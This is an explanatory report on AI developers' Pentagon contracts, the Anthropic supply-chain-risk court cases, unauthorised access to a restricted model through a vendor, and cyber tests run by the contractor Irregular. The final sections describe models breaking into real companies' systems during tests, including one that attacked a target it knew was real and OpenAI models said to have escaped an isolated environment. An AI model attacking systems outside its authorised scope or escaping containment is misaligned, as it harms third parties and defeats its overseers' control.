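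The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon redacted all of its text. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also redacted all the text of a section called "System Oversight". That section might support OpenAI's claims about control. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the companies' terms because The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's classified-network agreements.

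OpenAI knowingly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but it disclosed only part of the terms to the public. The permission is therefore a partly published exception to OpenAI's general rules. The Pentagon has not released the text that would show whether OpenAI also granted an unpublished waiver.

### Google's April 2026 agreement

On 27 April 2026, Google agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the deal and that Google confirmed amending its contract to provide access through an API. Neither Google nor the Pentagon published the terms. Most of what is known comes from the technology news site The Information, which cited one unnamed person. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike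 deal* confirmed through its own source that the agreement covers "all lawful use".

The Information reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Jerusalem Post, Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. PYMNTS quotes a sentence about domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either without appropriate human oversight and control. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

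Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the sentence has no legal force. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, he says it marks such uses as unwelcome but does not make them a breach of contract. The reported lack of a veto strongly supports his reading. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, adds that "appropriate human oversight" need not involve a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

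If the reports are right, Google granted an unpublished waiver when it agreed to help weaken its filters at the government's request. Adjusting filters can be reasonable, since ordinary ones can block legitimate work on disease or malicious software, but nothing in the reports suggests that Google may refuse a request it considers dangerous. More than 600 of its employees had urged the company not to sign, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports their concern that Google would be unable to monitor its models on classified networks.

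The agreement is harder to call an exception because Google had already dropped its general pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance in 2025. The company still says publicly that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract's version of this statement "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

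The next table compares the three sets of terms on two uses. Both are lawful, so a contract allowing "any lawful use" with no other limits would permit them.

| | Anthropic's 2024 exceptions | OpenAI's agreement, as amended | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking Americans with purchased data | Forbidden | Forbidden if deliberate | Discouraged, probably not forbidden |
| Letting a model direct a weapon where no law or policy requires human control | Forbidden | Not forbidden in the published text; OpenAI relies on filters and cloud-only access | Discouraged, probably not forbidden |
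| Who decides on changes to the filters? | Not stated | OpenAI, by its own account | The government may require Google's help |

### Should a supplier be able to say no?

Supporters of "any lawful use" argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic or Google. The military also has to answer for what it does with a model. Albergotti doubts that any AI company would accept responsibility for a failed operation, and expects the people who are accountable to make the decisions. Even Khlaaf, who is very critical of the Pentagon's AI contracts, finds it worrying that private companies make decisions about warfare that belong to states.

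This is a strong argument against letting a company direct military policy, but a weaker one for requiring a company to sell without conditions. When a supplier refuses to support a use, the government can still pursue it by buying another model or building its own. Congress is also elected, and many of these uses are lawful only because it has never considered them. In April 2026 Axios described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI, so the decision falls to the Pentagon. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that Congress and the public often cannot see whether military AI systems comply with the laws of war.

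Supporters also warn that a supplier's veto is dangerous during an operation, because a commander who has planned around a model could lose access to it if a filter misreads a request or an executive objects to the mission. The June memorandum largely addresses this concern.

A limit that both sides know in advance is much less dangerous than a supplier's ability to shut a model down at any time. If an agency knows it may not use a model to select targets, it can plan to use something else. Anthropic's terms for classified networks had limits of this kind, and Anthropic had no means of shutting Claude down. Filters are a harder case because they sometimes block things unexpectedly. The Pentagon has good reason to insist on testing them and approving changes, but it can do both without the right to have them weakened on request.

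Opponents of the clause object that a lawful use may still be unwise if the model is unreliable. The developer may know about weaknesses that the buyer has not found, and Anthropic argued that some uses are beyond what current models can do safely and reliably. One reply is that a developer can share this knowledge without having a veto. In their 2025 agreements, all four companies promised to take part in exercises that forecast the risks of their models, and OpenAI's published terms require rigorous testing of AI in autonomous systems. Both measures depend on the Pentagon listening to developers and testing carefully, and the Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons systems.

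Opponents also point out that legislation is slow. Until Congress acts, a contract may be the only limit on a lawful use. The usual answer is that Congress should pass better laws, which may be right in the long run. OpenAI took roughly this position in its July 2026 national security principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It wrote that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

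Competition makes such limits difficult to keep. Altman expected at least one other company, probably xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". A developer that keeps its limits may lose the contract without preventing the uses it prohibits. It still has some bargaining power, because Hegseth also ordered that the military receive the latest models within 30 days of public release, and a less restrictive supplier is a poor substitute if its model is clearly worse.

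The case for government control is stronger when a legislature has debated and allowed a use than when the use is lawful only because no law prohibits it. That case also depends on voters and Congress knowing what the government has agreed to, so it does not justify keeping the terms secret. OpenAI published its clauses on surveillance and weapons within days of signing, which suggests that the limits on a classified system can be made public even if some of its details must stay secret.

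## The dispute over Claude in US military systems

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms in February 2026, and within a week the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether that declaration was lawful. The dispute concerned two restrictions in Anthropic's usage policy. The policy reached the military through other companies, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions.

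### How Anthropic's limits reached the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did so through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Albergotti (2026) names two routes, Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir builds software for specific tasks and often adds a language model to make the software easier to use or to search data. Albergotti, who has spoken to people at Palantir, estimates that models like Claude usually make up 10% to 20% of an application.

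Anthropic's limits applied on these platforms because the partners had agreed to a usage policy for Pentagon work. By January 2026, this policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

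Anthropic's limits still applied when an integrator supplied Claude, unlike OpenAI's military ban, which did not extend to its models on Azure. This shows that a developer can use an integrator's contract to extend a limit to a customer it does not serve directly. But Anthropic relied on its partners and the Pentagon to respect the limits or ask before crossing them.

Albergotti reports that contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies asked to use Claude for tasks including surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic refused to make an exception. The limit probably had some effect in those cases, but a contractor that did not ask would have been much harder to stop.

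The Pentagon did not initially treat the restrictions as a security problem. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and then signed its July 2025 agreement with the company.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

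Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also warned that Claude, if used for domestic surveillance, could collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

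The two sides later disagreed about whether Anthropic had asked for a say in military operations. Michael wrote that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

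The court's description is fairer, because a call would have been needed only for a use that the contract already prohibited. But Michael's concern had some basis. If commanders needed an exception during a battle, they would need Anthropic's approval to use Claude, and a company executive might have only minutes to consider the request. A supplier that offers exceptions case by case gives its customer more flexibility, but also takes on decisions it may be badly placed to make.

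According to Albergotti, Pentagon planners also feared that they might rely on an integrator like Palantir and discover during an operation that a supplier's conditions prevented them from using Palantir's software. An agency that buys an integrator's software may never have negotiated with the supplier that set those conditions.

### The Venezuela operation

In January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Albergotti reports that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's software, but thinks Claude played no meaningful part in the capture.

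What Anthropic said to Palantir afterwards is disputed. A senior administration official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*) that an Anthropic executive contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. A defence official told Albergotti that the conversation happened during a regular check-in between the companies. The Palantir executive came away believing that Anthropic disapproved, worried that it might resist such uses in future, and told the Pentagon.

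Anthropic called Albergotti's account false. It said it had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

Michael's court declaration supports part of the officials' account. He stated that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in an operation. The court did not name the operation or the vendor, though the description fits the Venezuela raid and Palantir. The record also did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern.

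Some conversation very probably took place, but the evidence that Anthropic disapproved is weak, because it consists of officials describing what a Palantir executive had inferred. Anthropic's denial also doesn't rule out that the company asked a technical question about how Claude had performed, which a listener could have mistaken for an objection. Before the Pentagon took action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company did not object to the use, and the government did not dispute this in court.

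There is no good evidence that the operation broke either limit. Capturing a foreign leader is not mass surveillance of Americans, and none of the accounts describes Claude directing a weapon on its own. In his own memorandum, Michael called the use "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's terms with the main contractor. This does not show that the Pentagon kept to the limits in all its other work with Claude. Anthropic could not see that work, and no one asked the courts to investigate it.

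Michael's memorandum nevertheless listed the inquiry among the Pentagon's reasons for considering Anthropic a risk. Counting such inquiries against a developer makes it harder to rely on limits that exist only in a contract. A developer that cannot monitor a model has to ask somebody how the customer is using it, and the integrator is the obvious company to ask. If the integrator reports the question and the customer treats it as a sign of disloyalty, developers will have a strong reason to stop asking.

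### The ultimatum and the designations

Albergotti reports that the conversation about the raid led to a rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The conversation may have made the dispute worse, but it did not start it, since the Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" months before. Axios also reported the official's more general complaint that it was often unclear what fell within the two prohibited categories, and that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic was unworkable. The official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were behind in specialised government work.

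Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

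Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused the day before the deadline. He called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might eventually become critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI reliable enough for them, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He added that Anthropic would help with the transition if the Pentagon chose another supplier.

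On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

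The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Federal agencies acted quickly. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the State Department told staff to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The Pentagon could therefore pressure Anthropic through the same contractors and integrators that had brought Claude into government.

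### Why the case went to two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to purchasing across the federal government. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under the second law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the designation under the first law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, in a federal district court in California.

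The two laws define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it. Much of the disagreement is over whether manipulation has to be hostile.

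### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the Section 3252 designation and the two orders on 26 March. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the government then removed the risk labels and let employees and contractors continue using Claude. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Lin found that Section 3252 was aimed at covert acts and hacking, while Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The government argued that a company hostile enough to criticise the Pentagon might later sabotage its own model. Lin found no basis for that inference, especially after months of cordial negotiations in which Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

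Hegseth had to show that less intrusive measures were unavailable. He asserted this, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to use its ordinary purchasing powers to stop buying Claude.

Lin also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Michael's memorandum linked the growing risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had maintained usage restrictions for two years without the Pentagon calling the company a risk. Officials had also continued to negotiate a contract after the designation, which Lin believed they would not have done if they had feared sabotage. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before the designation.

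Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI company it liked, so the ruling did not entitle Anthropic to supply the department. Even if Anthropic won in court, it might not get its limits into another contract.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

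On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account. The majority decided that Anthropic's earlier influence was enough. As the law firms describe it, the argument has roughly four steps:

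1. Anthropic trains Claude and can supply new versions, so it influences what the model will do.
2. A model may refuse a task because of that training, even if its developer no longer has access to it.
3. A refusal during a military operation could cost lives.
4. The Pentagon may therefore reasonably treat the developer's influence as a risk, whatever the developer's motives.

Anthropic objected that "otherwise manipulate" should have a hostile meaning because it ends a list of hostile acts. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, relying on Anthropic's later petition, quotes the majority's conclusion that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

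The majority also deferred to the Pentagon on the facts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because the case involved national security. The judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. If the second point refers to the Venezuela inquiry, it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection.

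On free speech, the majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's public advocacy and the designation, which it attributed to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. It also excused the lack of advance notice, partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe reports that she read Section 4713 as requiring the same kind of malicious intent as Section 3252, and so would have found the Pentagon's use of Section 4713 unlawful. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

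| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice invalidate the designation? | Yes | No |
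| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The different laws explain only part of the split. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that Section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic lacked one, so the two designations could in principle be treated differently, as they were. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motives from largely the same events. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower action, since Trump's and Hegseth's public orders were before the California court. Those orders are the clearest evidence of retaliation, because they attacked Anthropic's ideology and went well beyond what the Pentagon needed to replace a supplier.

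### Can training count as manipulation?

The majority was right that a developer can constrain a customer without having access to the model afterwards, because trained refusals remain in the model's weights. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, which addressed the fear that it might interfere during an operation, but not the fear that it had already trained the model to refuse some requests.

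The Pentagon can test for such refusals before it deploys a new version. The California court found that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, and the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The tests could still miss a rare refusal, especially one triggered by circumstances that nobody thought to include. The risk is somewhat greater if the developer objects to a use and might train the next model to refuse it.

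There was little evidence that this had happened with Claude. The known refusals, at the CDC, came from the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and there was no sign that Anthropic had introduced them to obstruct the agency. The contract's restrictions were also separate from the model's training, so Anthropic could prohibit a use without training Claude to recognise and refuse it.

The argument also applies to every developer, since all of them decide how to train their models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority's reasoning is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to test AI systems carefully, but a much weaker justification for singling out Anthropic. Anthropic differed from the other developers in refusing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

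The wording of Section 4713 gives each side some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others may not require malice. But although "any person" includes someone who is not an enemy but commits sabotage, the phrase does not settle which acts create a risk. If manipulation includes any control over how a product works, the definition seems to cover almost every supplier.

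Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a broader interpretation would cover a logistics company that refused to send employees into a war zone without adequate protection, or a cloud company that threatened to suspend an unpaid account. Both could deny the government something it needed, but neither is much like sabotage. Henderson's interpretation avoids this problem and would still let the Pentagon refuse to buy from a company whose terms it disliked.

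### Removal and the request for a rehearing

Neither ruling forces the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits. Even under the California ruling, it can buy another company's model. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contractors' work. A developer can therefore hold a state to a limit on how it uses a model only as long as the state wants the model enough to accept that limit.

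Contractors now have to work out where they use Claude. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' analyses, they need not remove it or certify its removal until a Pentagon contracting officer gives written instructions. The restriction then applies to work under that contract, including subcontractors' work, but not necessarily to the contractor's unrelated business. A contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" before stating that it will not use a prohibited product, which could be difficult if Claude is part of software bought from another company.

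The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. It is unclear how much of Claude it had removed by then. In mid-October, Steptoe noted that the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it had to do to apply the exclusion broadly. The National Law Review nevertheless advised defence contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement. The California court's permanent injunction remained in force but protected Anthropic only from the other designation and related orders.

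On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. The two sides had evidently not settled the case by then.

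Courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing, but this one has better prospects than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

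## Restricted models in the hands of vendors and test contractors

AI developers also give outside firms access to their models for work such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities. These firms may use models unavailable to ordinary customers, sometimes with safeguards switched off. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to a restricted Anthropic model through a vendor. That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests built by the contractor Irregular.

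### Delegation, circumvention and theft

A developer remains answerable for tasks it delegates to other firms. If it hires a firm to test its model, it must still keep the promises it made to the public in its safety framework. If the firm makes a mistake, the developer has to explain why its precautions did not prevent it.

Some outside organizations with access to a developer's model are doing their own work rather than a task the developer delegated to them. A bank that uses a restricted model to find flaws in its own software is a customer. Microsoft was also running its own business when it sold OpenAI's models under Microsoft's terms.

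A developer circumvents its own limit if it uses a contractor to get a result that its rules forbid, but not if those rules would let its own staff do the same work. An outsider who misuses a contractor's access may also be circumventing a limit, but in that case the developer is the victim.

Theft of weights is a separate problem, because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. If someone has only another person's login, the developer or vendor can end the access by closing the account, though this does not undo any harm already done.

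### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, received access to strengthen their security before a wider release. Restricting access was therefore one of Anthropic's main safeguards.

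On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* gives that date as 7 April. The group reportedly gained access partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

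Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had seen. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. This is strong evidence that the group could use the model. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's claim that the group did not use the model for cybersecurity purposes. The evidence for this claim is probably weaker, because a demonstration cannot show what people did with the model on other days.

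Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, it added that it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. It did not confirm the contractor's role or when the access began, and the vendor's name remained unclear.

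A week later, the state of California circulated a security bulletin, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). Citing public reporting, it put the number of unauthorised users at three. It also said that Anthropic had reported revoking their access and had no other concerns about access control. The bulletin is evidence of what Anthropic was telling people by 28 April, but the state does not claim to have checked Anthropic's account.

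Neither Bloomberg nor Anthropic reported that anyone had copied the weights, although Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline describes the model as "leaked". The group apparently used a running model in a vendor's environment, so revoking access could end the incident. The group had had access for about two weeks when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it may have learned of the problem from journalists rather than from its own monitoring.

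David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Some invented numbers show why he may be right. Suppose that 2,000 people can use a model and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of letting in an outsider. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

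1 − 0.999^2,000 ≈ 0.86

Careful vetting can lower the risk from each person, but adding partners and vendors raises the total risk again. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group had got in, China must already have done so. He offered no evidence for this, and the Discord group had a contractor among its members, an advantage other outsiders may have lacked.

The group, not Anthropic, circumvented the company's limit on who could use the model. Anthropic had given the vendor access for work and never agreed to let the forum's members use it. Anthropic was still responsible for the result because it had chosen to trust the vendor with a model it considered too dangerous to release.

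### The tests at Irregular

Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, tests AI models for their developers. It usually tells a model to carry out a cyberattack inside a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, and scores how well the model does. Frenkel reports in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* that Irregular has about 45 employees and sets some impossible tasks so that it can score the techniques a model tries.

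Anthropic made the first disclosure on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's environment was online because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies.

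In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

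The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic had not noticed them at the time either. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed its own incident at Irregular. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company describes a model attacking a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) makes clear that this was separate from the Hugging Face attack, which Frenkel's article attributes to an Irregular test. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped from the company's own isolated environment through a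 previously unknown flaw, whereas the internet connection at Irregular was already open.

Meta followed on 5 August, after a news report about the incident earlier that day. Griffin and Metz identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta had told the model to hack a fictitious company, but it broke into a real one whose website used the same name. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the model changed the company's internal environment.

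The next table compares what the developers disclosed about the tests at Irregular.

| Developer | Who supplied the environment? | Which safeguards were reduced? | How did the developer explain the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular; Anthropic wrote the instructions | Filters and misuse monitoring off; trained refusals kept | A misunderstanding between the companies, with failures by both |
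| OpenAI | Irregular | Safeguards deliberately off, without a public list | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | Irregular | Not specified | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" |

Irregular does not dispute that its environment was at fault. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in "a single evaluation scenario", which Irregular says it fixed before 30 July. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. The companies may be using "scenario" differently. Irregular might mean a shared technical set-up, for example, while Anthropic means the story given to the model. The discrepancy matters because a fault in one exercise is easier to rule out elsewhere than a fault in the system that runs many exercises.

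Outsiders cannot easily verify Irregular's account of its corrective measures. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, complained that the company's post gave no dates or named owners for the measures and that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". While its audit was still under way, Irregular also said that there were no active issues, but its technology chief, Omer Nevo, told Calcalist that "we still have a lot to improve".

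### Who was responsible

None of the incidents at Irregular could have happened without the open internet connection. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called preventing such access a matter of "basic control measures." Irregular bears much of the blame because it had promised its clients an isolated environment, or at least let them believe they had one.

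Meta's explanation is incomplete because it names only Irregular's mistake. The developer chooses the contractor, decides which safeguards to remove and trains the model. Anthropic's more detailed account shows how all three contributed. Its instructions to Claude falsely stated that there was no internet access and did not specify which systems Claude could attack. A person in the same position might also have mistaken a real website for part of the exercise, at least for a while.

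Anthropic also had access to the transcripts. It could have watched the runs and stopped them, whereas it cannot read what Claude is doing on the Pentagon's classified networks. Instead, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests had ended. A major effort that spring had improved Anthropic's internal security but had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all".

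In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because Claude had reasoned that the real systems were simulated. It withdrew much of that defence in September. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack the company anyway. Anthropic called these tendencies biased reasoning and recklessness.

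Under the revised account, some of the responsibility shifts from Irregular to Anthropic. Better isolation would have contained the models, but better training might have led them to stop even with the connection open. Anthropic had already said in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is the right approach for a developer that delegates a dangerous task, because the organisations its models attacked had no say in choosing the contractor.

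Irregular's work for both Anthropic and Meta helped bring the problem to light. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's July review. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, so it probably benefited from Anthropic's decision to check old tests. But Irregular waited to publish its report until all affected clients had commented, out of respect for their processes. A contractor paid by developers has good commercial reasons to let them speak first, even when other organisations need the warning.

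### Why outside tests need weaker safeguards

Safety frameworks tie a model's safeguards to its abilities, so developers have to find out what the model can do. If a filter blocks a hacking exercise, the tester learns that the filter worked, but not whether the model could have completed the attack, which an attacker who got past the filter would discover. Testers therefore need weaker safeguards when they measure the model's abilities and the complete system when they test the safeguards.

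Developers vary in how many safeguards they remove for testing. Anthropic switched off filters and monitoring for the tests at Irregular but kept the model's safety training. Developers sometimes use a "helpful-only" version, which also lacks the usual trained refusals. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious insider could abuse such a version. The risk of abuse is greater at a test contractor than at a customer of the public model, because the contractor's model already has protections removed.

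The missing filters would probably have made a difference. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result is plausible because the models were openly carrying out cyberattacks.

A developer could avoid handing out weakened models by doing all the tests itself, but the public would then have to trust its results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that meaningful assurance requires outsiders with deep access to non-public information. They also say that this access is currently poorly defined. It usually rests on individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, standards are at an early stage, and the developer can strongly influence what the tester examines and publishes.

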